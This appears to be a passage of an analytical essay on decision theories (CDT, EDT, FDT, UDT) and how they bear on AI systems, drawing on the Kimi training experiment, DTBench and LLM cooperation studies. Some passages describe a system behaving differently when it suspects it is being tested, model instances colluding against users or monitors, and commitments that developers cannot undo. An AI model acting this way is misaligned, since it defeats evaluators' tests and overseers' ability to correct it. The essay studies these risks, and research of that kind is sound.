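Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT matches or beats its rivals on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. This restriction excludes the mind reader who rewards followers of EDT. It also excludes a mind reader who pays people for what they would do in some other problem, such as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

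One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows why the definition needs more work. Somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, so the game seems to meet the definition. But an FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. They consider the game unfair to the FDT agent, and would rather compare its result with that of a CDT agent when the stored copy is of a CDT agent. They do not know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem, or whether one always exists. They also say they do not yet know what it would mean, formally, for a decision theory to be optimal.

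Which problems count as fair also depends on the theory. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, the payoff in a fair problem for an updateless theory may depend on how the agent would behave given any input. For a version of timeless decision theory that updates, the payoff may depend only on how the agent behaves given the input it actually received. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails gets $1,000 only if it would have paid on heads, so its prize depends on its response to an input it did not receive. UDT's supporters can therefore count the game as a fair test, while supporters of the updating theory can exclude it.

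Choosing which problems count as fair comes close to choosing the theory. A causal decision theorist could narrow the class of fair problems further, to those where an act affects the payoff only through what it causes. That would exclude Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, leaving few problems where CDT loses.

#### Scoring by the prior

Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, makes the claim of best performance more precise. For UDT, "gets the most utility" means that its policy has the highest expected value under its own prior. MacAskill finds this standard unconvincing. If your prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus, he thinks that scoring by the prior would favour avocado. Demski answers that the best policy under the prior is to take whichever kind you turn out to like, so a UDT agent also chooses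 hummus.

That answer works for sandwiches but does not resolve MacAskill's main example, Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. She left a note saying that she had predicted the right-hand box. The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

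Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Before the prediction, the policy of taking the left-hand box whatever the note says has an expected loss of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, while the policy of taking the right-hand box loses $100. An FDT agent therefore takes the left-hand box, even though it can see the bomb. CDT and EDT agents compare a loss of $1,000,000 with a loss of $100 and take the right-hand box. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will give it should take the one that gives it most.

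Demski replies that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it. An agent that would take the left-hand box almost never finds a bomb there, and he would judge the agent by how it does across all the cases. Even if he and MacAskill agree on every probability and payoff, they disagree about whether to evaluate the choice before or after the agent sees the bomb. Comparing scores cannot settle this disagreement, because the scores depend on when the choice is evaluated.

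Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more broadly in *Winning isn't enough* that "good performance" either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or assumes an objective that is connected to the agent's ultimate goals only if one adds substantive assumptions. They think people also need principles that do not rest on performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. For example, a score calculated using a prior cannot also justify that prior.

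### Theories that recommend their own replacement

The second reply is that CDT refutes itself by telling agents to stop using it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, but they report that Burgess and Joyce think temporal inconsistency can be rational.

Burgess's argument in *The Newcomb Problem* helps explain the view. He argues that the good expected outcome of one-boxing relies on hypothetical evidence, which the agent would have if it took one box. Ordinary expected outcomes rely only on evidence the agent has while it deliberates. Before the forecast, an agent can use that evidence to conclude that a commitment would change what goes into the box. After the forecast, it concludes that nothing it does would change the contents. On this view, the advice changes because the agent's situation does, and neither piece of advice is a mistake.

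A "decision theory" can be either a standard that determines which acts are rational or a procedure that an agent runs to choose. MacAskill compares this to chess, where the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. Similarly, an act utilitarian judges acts by how much they increase total wellbeing, but someone who tries to calculate this before every act may do less good than someone who simply keeps promises and is kind to friends.

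Applied to CDT, the standard implies that installing a one-boxing procedure before the forecast is rational, because installing it has the best effects, and that taking one box later is irrational. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different acts. Schwarz treats the first as uncontroversial, but he says that an agent that binds itself turns its later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making its own decision.

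People can change their minds about Newcomb's problem when they start evaluating decision procedures instead of acts. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a writer who once took the problem as proof that being irrational can sometimes be beneficial. He later decided that he should have asked which decision theory leads to the greatest payoff, not which decision does. A causal decision theorist would reply that both questions are good but have different answers.

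MacAskill proposes "global" causal decision theory, which applies the causal standard to acts, dispositions and everything else. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Causal decision theory also no longer appears to refute itself. But this does not make agents converge on one theory, because an evidential theorist can apply the evidential standard just as widely, and the two standards still favour different procedures once the predictor has made her forecast.

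#### Self-effacing theories

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it would lead its followers to make themselves believe some other theory. He imagines that Satan rules the universe, knows which theory of rationality is best, and makes belief in it have bad effects by the theory's own standard. Followers of the best theory would then have reason to give it up, but this would not show that it was false. Similarly, if believing in utilitarianism made someone act worse by utilitarian standards, that would not show that wellbeing does not matter.

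Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Parfit's Satan is unfair because he punishes people for what they believe, while Newcomb's predictor responds to what they do. This difference is real, and it makes CDT's case look worse than that of Satan's victims. But the reply from self-refutation would then rely on the idea of a fair problem, which still has no formal definition. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their argument about commitments gets its force from the argument from utility, so the difficulties with the first reply also apply to the second.

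The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows a conflict between Guaranteed Payoffs and self-endorsement. An agent that sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other is certain of its payoffs, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires it to take both. Before the forecast, however, a one-boxing procedure is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing procedure $11,000, by CDT, EDT or FDT. A theory that satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs and evaluates procedures in any of these ways therefore recommends replacing itself. MacAskill keeps Guaranteed Payoffs, while Yudkowsky and Soares keep self-endorsement. Both principles are attractive, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

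### Letting the system do philosophy first

Philosophers who change their minds about Newcomb's problem do so by weighing arguments, testing principles against cases and deciding which intuitions to trust, usually without calculating the expected value of the change. An AI system might be able to do the same.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, suggested in 2019 that it would be better for a system to start by spending its computing power on finding and fixing flaws in decision theories than on applying any particular theory. Any decision theory that people devise might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, or might make a system bad at cooperating, negotiating or making commitments quickly enough. The system would keep looking for such flaws until its own philosophical work led it to do something else. Dai distinguishes doing good philosophy from reasoning using whatever decision theory the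 system has at the time.

He also regards bad philosophy as a serious risk. He worries less about a system choosing CDT or son-of-CDT than about it making a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long, which would give that agent an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal that favoured itself. The example also shows a difficulty for the proposal, because the system needs some way to decide what to think about, and for how long, before it has chosen a decision theory.

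Yudkowsky was sceptical of such proposals in 2012. He granted that a machine could in principle answer a philosophical question that its makers cannot, but he thought it very unreliable to claim that a computation would give the correct answer without knowing how to find that answer oneself. He thought philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure gives the right answer, not because they are well-specified questions that need more computing power than a human brain has. He compared the latter view to imagining a program that needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. Somebody who knew the right procedure, he thought, could probably run it with fairly little computation.

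Dai has argued the opposite, and Yudkowsky's objection is weaker if people can recognise good reasoning without knowing what conclusion it will reach. Mathematicians, for example, can specify what counts as a proof of a conjecture without knowing whether the conjecture is true. But decision theory has no such agreed check. People who judge a system's reasoning by whether it respects Guaranteed Payoffs will approve of different conclusions from those who judge it by whether the resulting theory endorses itself.

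Designers would also have to make the system act on its conclusions. Suppose that, after a predictor has made her forecast, the system concludes that FDT is the correct theory. If it still uses CDT to decide what to install, it calculates that switching would cost it $1,000 in the present game, and it has no reason to switch unless it also values following the correct theory. So besides reasoning without its present theory, the system must let its conclusion override that theory.

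Christiano's suggestion provides such a connection, because his system would be motivated to adopt whatever decision theory people would endorse on reflection. In his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he also questions how much harm an imperfect interim theory would do. Yudkowsky has argued that it could lead to catastrophe, either through exotic failures or because designers without a good theory would have to use a less principled approach. Christiano finds this argument especially weak for systems that choose each act by what people would want them to do. He expects the robustness that designers need anyway to rule out some of the exotic failures, and he doesn't think blackmail or Pascal's mugging would come up.

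Deferring to people makes the system's starting theory matter less, but it gives a single answer only if human reflection leads to one. Decision theorists have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. To work out what people would conclude after ideal reflection, a system would need to know whose reflection counts, how long it lasts and which arguments people hear first. If different answers to these questions led to different theories, whoever answered them would be choosing the theory.

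### Choosing a theory for choosing theories

An agent that is unsure which theory is correct could give each one some weight. For example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem might be 95% confident in CDT and 5% confident in EDT. According to CDT, one-boxing is $1,000 worse than two-boxing, and according to EDT it is $979,000 better. If the agent weights these figures by its confidence in each theory, one-boxing is better by 0.05 × $979,000 − 0.95 × $1,000 = $48,000. It would take one box as long as its confidence in EDT was above about 0.1%. If it instead follows whichever theory it considers more probable, it takes both boxes.

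The agent must now choose between averaging and following the more probable theory. It may be unsure which to choose, and also unsure how to handle that uncertainty, so it can always look for a rule one level higher. Economists face a related regress when they model limited reasoners, as the title of Barton Lipman's 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* suggests.

*Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (Trammell 2021) describes circumstances in which the regress is harmless. The result assumes that the "choiceworthiness" of acts is cardinal, so that it makes sense to say how much better one act is than another, and that some further criteria hold, which are too weak to single out any decision theory. Under these assumptions, an agent's hierarchy of doubts converges, giving each act in a finite set a precise value. Weaker criteria are enough if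 the hierarchy may continue beyond all the finite levels.

A toy example, simpler than Trammell's setting, shows how an endless series of doubts can lead to a definite number. Suppose an agent is considering two rules for averaging theories. One gives CDT 90% of the weight and EDT 10%, and the other gives them equal weight. One-boxing is better by $97,000 under the first rule and by $489,000 under the second. Since the agent is unsure which rule to use, it averages these two results, once with a 90–10 split and once with equal weights, and gets $136,200 and $293,000. Each further level of averaging reduces the gap between the figures by 60%, and both approach about $162,333 in favor of one-boxing, so the agent can take one box without deciding which rule is correct.

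But the number depends on the agent's starting weights. If the uneven rule gave EDT only 0.01% of the weight at every level, the figures would approach about −$804, and the agent would take both boxes. The two agents in this example each get a unique answer, but not the same one. Trammell's result likewise concerns what a given agent's hierarchy converges to. It does not show that agents with different hierarchies would reach the same values or all come to accept one decision theory.

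The agents must also agree on how to compare the theories' figures. The toy example puts CDT's $1,000 and EDT's $979,000 on the same scale. If an agent gave CDT's figure a thousand times as much weight, it would need to be more than 50% confident in EDT for averaging to favour taking one box. Neither theory includes a rule for converting its units into the other's.

A program that has to act cannot consult an endless series of rules one by one. At some point it runs code that combines the verdicts it has, and it does not use a higher rule to choose that code. Its conclusions about decision theory may then depend more on how it weighs arguments than on whether it began with CDT or EDT. Agents with different methods could still reach the same theory if the arguments for it could persuade many kinds of reasoners, as a proof can persuade mathematicians who disagree about much else. Nobody has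 yet found such an argument for any of the theories considered here.

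## What can be predicted about future AI systems

Unless some argument would persuade every capable reasoner to adopt the same decision theory, predicting which one an AI system will use has to start from how that system came to make choices the way it does. The agents in the worked examples apply one formula to every choice, including the choice of a successor. It is not obvious that the AI systems companies now build work this way.

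### Whether the idealised model applies

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to continue text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Nobody writes CDT or FDT into its code. If it has a decision procedure, that procedure is a pattern in its behaviour that may vary with the wording of a problem.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) includes a transcript in which Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, must either hold or slash its price at a market stall while another instance of Kimi makes the same decision for a rival stall. Kimi first concludes that slashing is the dominant option, as CDT would. It then notices that its copy will probably reason the same way and leans towards holding. It wavers several more times before settling on holding. It is hard to say which single formula it was applying.

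A system's decision procedure can also change without the system choosing the change. Developers might retrain a system because they dislike how it bargains, and they would judge the result by their own standard. Automatic training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even if nobody has thought about decision theory. The successor map S(T) describes a different case, in which a system designs its own successor, as one that does AI research might.

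### Soto's forecast

Soto finds it conceivable that a superintelligence's decision theory will be mostly "up for grabs" and "pretty path dependent", so that different training or a different history could change how it deals with other superintelligences. He considers several hopes that people have placed in updatelessness:

- Most superintelligences will converge on the same neatly specified degree of updatelessness.
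- That degree will be high.
- They will all be able to reason from roughly the same position of ignorance, and so trade without communicating.
- They will easily reach efficient bargains without racing to commit.

He does not consider this "very likely" (above 80%) and leans towards calling it "unlikely" (below 50%). It is unclear whether these figures apply to each hope or to all of them together. They are one researcher's judgement, and he did not calculate them from a model.

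One of Soto's reasons concerns which agents would survive. Committing to a policy because it looks best under a prior is a bet that the prior is right. An agent that always dares in the game of Chicken does very well if most others swerve and very badly if they don't. Soto compares agents that commit this way to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Suppose a bet triples the stake half the time and loses it otherwise. Gamblers who stake everything on ten successive bets end with about 58 times their money on average, but 1,023 out of 1,024 of them end with nothing. More cautious gamblers win less on average but last longer, and agents that keep updating might outlast updateless ones in the same way.

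Agents that update could also lose most of their resources to others who exploit them. Soto does not know which effect would be stronger, and he thinks this may differ between training a single system and competition among many. A commenter on his argument points out that updateless commitments help only against parties who can predict the agent better than chance, and that an agent can easily make itself hard to predict, for instance by using a quantum random number generator. If many agents did that, there would be less pressure to become updateless.

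Training also rewards rules of thumb that work on the training tasks, and a system later has to extend these rules to unfamiliar situations. Soto is very uncertain about which rules training produces and how systems would extend them. He does not expect greater intelligence to remove this uncertainty. A superintelligence would understand game theory better than people do, but so would the superintelligences it dealt with, and the value of most commitments would still depend on guesses about the others.

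### What trial and error selects

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat acts that earned a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies simple learners that estimate the reward for each act from experience and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner will take one box, but not what it will do on a given occasion. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The clear box always contains 5. At any given p, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so the learner comes to favour taking both, which lowers p. If it settles on a policy, it takes both boxes every time and earns 5 a round, while a learner that always took one box would earn 10.

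More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it might choose has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate, which normally requires it to keep trying every act.

Small changes to the learner or the predictor can change the end point. A learner that stops experimenting can settle on taking one box because it never observes that taking both would pay more. A learner also comes to take one box if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, because one-boxing then has the higher average payoff. Earlier work found that learners that assign values to whole policies, instead of to acts, converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected value.

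Even a single learner in a single game can have several possible end points. Suppose it plays against an opponent who uses the same probabilities, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, so early experience could determine which one the learner reaches. In other games, the learner may have no end point. When Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10, against an opponent with the learner's own probabilities, one type of learner kept switching between moves for longer and longer periods. They conjecture that it never settles, but they proved this only for a different game, built for the proof.

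These learners store a few numbers and have no opinions about decision theory. The Kimi experiment tested whether a similar pressure could change a language model's views. Kimi trained on 32 problems like the one about the stalls, each a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Each player gets 1 if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. At each training step, Kimi made 16 attempts at a problem, and each attempt's score was its average result against the other 15. Training reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

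Suppose 12 attempts hold and 4 slash. An attempt that holds averages (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) ÷ 15 = 0.47, and one that slashes averages (12 × 2) ÷ 15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes slashing more likely. If this continues until every attempt slashes, the average falls to 0, whereas a group that always held would average 1. A scoring rule that compared whole groups would make holding more likely.

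After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory, includes 130 questions about attitudes. Kimi switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 of these, and switched the other way on 2.

The change did not make Kimi consistent. When asked whether cooperating against a twin in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi never answered yes before training, but did so in 18 of 20 attempts afterward. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it never answered yes, before or after training.

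The experiment also shows how far training can depart from the successor map. A successor that always holds is worth 1 by the reasoning that led Kimi to hold in the early transcript, and one that always slashes is worth 0. A system that chose its successor by that reasoning would have rejected the one that training produced.

The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies would train models on problems that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. In ordinary multi-agent training, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker, but there could be far more of that training, and nobody has a good estimate of the net effect.

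### What answers about Newcomb's problem show

DTBench grew out of a dataset that Oesterheld and co-authors published in 2024. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), the 2024 study found that models that did better on the decision theory questions, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Besides the 130 questions about attitudes, the benchmark now has 407 with correct answers, such as what EDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing gets 40% of the 407 right, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, so the best models have little left to learn about what the theories imply.

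The link between ability and attitudes has persisted. On the benchmark, the correlation between ability and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The cause is unknown. A defender of convergence could argue that better reasoners come to agree, but the models may also have learned from many of the same online discussions, or from each other's output. The Kimi result shows that further training can shift a model back towards CDT.

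It is also unclear what the models are converging on. EDT and FDT give the same answer on most of the attitude questions. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, sorted 17 on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT and found that only 2 separate theories that update from theories that don't. In the Kimi study, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 attempts when asked directly. But a commenter on the correlation figures reported that Fable takes both boxes under an ordinary prompt and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

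*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) warns that a model's stated reasons may not match what drives its choices. It found that all the models tested took one box, but a pilot test suggested that models were less willing to cooperate with a twin, although the two problems have much the same structure.

A system's answer to Newcomb's problem is not enough to predict which decision procedure it would install in itself. A CDT agent that recommends taking both boxes would still install a one-boxing procedure if it could do so before the prediction was made. Two systems that give opposite answers could therefore build successors that behave identically in the next game.

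Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, came closer to testing self-modification by asking models whether they wanted to change their own preferences. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 compare pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could drain the resources of an agent with such preferences by charging it a little for each swap. Over 50 random sets of six cards, GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked the model whether it wanted to remove the cycle, GPT-4 chose to do so every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

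Both models are now old, and neither modified anything. A preference cycle is also more like losing at poker than like two-boxing, because an agent with almost any aims can see that the cycle leaves it worse off. GPT-4's answers are some evidence that more capable models are inclined to repair faults of this kind, but they don't show how a model would choose between son-of-CDT and UDT, since an agent using either one would approve of keeping it.

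### Conditional predictions

A useful forecast therefore has to include its conditions. The table shows what a future system would do at each end point it might reach, supposing it chooses its successor by expected value, foresees the relevant problems and can rewrite itself using few resources. The entries are for cases where the opaque box stays closed, the system is sure it is not a simulation, and the coin is fair according to the UDT system's prior.

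| Situation | Son-of-CDT | Son-of-EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, forecast after the modification | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast before the modification | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, scan and toss after the modification | pays | pays | pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, scan before the modification, heads seen after it | refuses | pays | pays |
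| Counterfactual mugging, heads seen before the modification | refuses | refuses | pays |

Predictions are safest when other parties study the system after the modification and respond only to how it behaves. In those cases, whichever of the three end points it has reached, the system should keep bargains with people who can read its intentions and refuse to pay blackmailers who work from its current code. The predictions differ between end points when another party made its forecast before the modification, or when the system already knew the fact that a bargain depends on.

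A tester could check for those differences by forecasting the system's choice twice, once from a saved version that predates its modification and once from the current version. Each forecast would then be used in a Newcomb game with a real prize. A son-of-CDT system would take two boxes in the first game and one in the second. To identify a UDT system, the tester could offer a bet like Omega's on an event whose outcome the system knew before it changed. The tester could also have the system write a procedure for a new agent and look for a clause that treats old forecasts differently from new ones.

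Such tests have a particular weakness with causal reasoners. A system under evaluation has good reason to suspect that somebody is running it to predict what it will do elsewhere. A CDT agent that thinks it may be the simulation can have reason to take one box, so it could take one box in a test and then take both once it was sure it was no longer being tested.

### Cooperation among similar systems

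Some people expect AI systems to cooperate without communicating, because each can infer the others' choices from its own. This is most plausible for copies of one system. They share their training, so they will probably settle on the same decision theory, even if nobody can predict which one.

Settling on the same decision theory does not guarantee that two systems will cooperate. Two copies of a UDT system cooperate with each other, but two systems that split from a common CDT ancestor before either modified itself may treat each other's moves as fixed and both defect. Copies of a language model may also choose differently by chance, even with identical instructions. If each independently cooperates 75% of the time, both cooperate in about 56% of games.

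The most direct evidence about systems that are merely alike comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told nine language models how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had each model make every decision ten times. In a single prisoner's dilemma with no mention of similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. The ninth, the older GPT-4o, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level of similarity.

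Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same move, and usually assumed that the opponent would otherwise defect. Let b be that probability, and let the payoffs be 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. This reasoning is close to EDT's. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of its decisions, and never cooperated at 100%.

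These differences matter when models from different companies meet. If an opponent that cooperates at 90% similarity plays GPT 5.4 mini, and both receive a score of 90%, the opponent gets 0 and GPT 5.4 mini gets 3. A measured score might not reveal the difference, because models could agree about a great deal and still disagree about whether agreement is a reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues compared five models, including GPT 5.4 mini, on tests of personality, moral judgement and decision theory, and every pair scored at least 62% for similarity.

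The source of the score had surprisingly little effect on the models' choices. Some models cooperated even when the researchers told them the score came from coin tosses or dice rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Anyone who could supply a false score might therefore get a model to cooperate and then exploit it. Future models may examine such claims more critically.

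Cooperation among AI systems is not always good for people. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties. For example, if a company asks one instance of a model to check another's work, the two may be able to coordinate without communicating. Using models from different developers would make such coordination less likely, but would also make useful cooperation less reliable.

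### Whether developers must choose a theory in advance

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that developers can't leave decision theory to a sufficiently capable system, because a CDT system would remain exploitable after improving itself. Developers could leave it to the system if reflection had only one end point. The Kimi result suggests that training for an unrelated purpose might accidentally determine which decision theory a system uses. A system might also make a hasty commitment that its developers cannot undo.

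Developers who wanted to fix a system's decision theory in place would first have to know which theory to choose. If they chose wrongly, the system's approval of its own decision procedure would help preserve the mistake. Choosing FDT or UDT would still leave much of the work undone, because neither is fully specified. Soto thinks strong updateless commitments, as currently understood, would be bad because they would make bargaining more dangerous.

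According to one account, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares have worked on these theories, also don't aim to build the right theory into a machine. They would accept correct reasoning arising incidentally, as long as it does arise and the system is safe. They study decision theory because CDT and EDT give strange advice, which suggests that people still misunderstand how decision-making works.

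Developers could also wait and get help from AI systems, as Christiano's proposal to defer to human reflection would allow. How long they can wait depends on when systems start to reconsider their own foundations. Lucassen and colleagues ask whether people can safely give a system useful research only if its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its developers intended, would survive the system's own reflection. They suspect that long projects require a habit of abandoning plans that no longer make sense, which a system might eventually apply to the goals it was given.

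To test whether models reconsider a method that isn't working, one experiment gave them quadratic equations that do not factor neatly and told them to try factoring first. The models were interrupted at intervals and asked whether they should change their method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched to the quadratic formula, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. This is only weak evidence about goals, because giving up a method of solving an equation is very different from giving up a goal.

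AI help in choosing between decision theories might not be good enough in time. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combine three tests of how well models reason about questions that experiments can't easily settle. One of the three measures how well models judge arguments. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had a combined score of 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Models already know what each decision theory recommends, but they are less reliable at the sort of argument that might decide between them.

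The case for choosing a complete theory now is therefore weak, but developers still have reason to pay attention to the subject. The Kimi researchers propose that one team try to produce sympathy for CDT through realistic training while another team tries to prevent it. Developers could run tests like theirs throughout training without first agreeing on the right answer. Soto suggests that if a young system seems about to make a naive commitment, developers could teach it some ideas already known to be safe, such as ways of bargaining that make conflict less harmful for everyone.

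It would also be prudent to stop a system from permanently rewriting its decision procedure while these questions remain open. One drawback is that a CDT system's eventual successor would two-box against everyone who studied the system during the delay.
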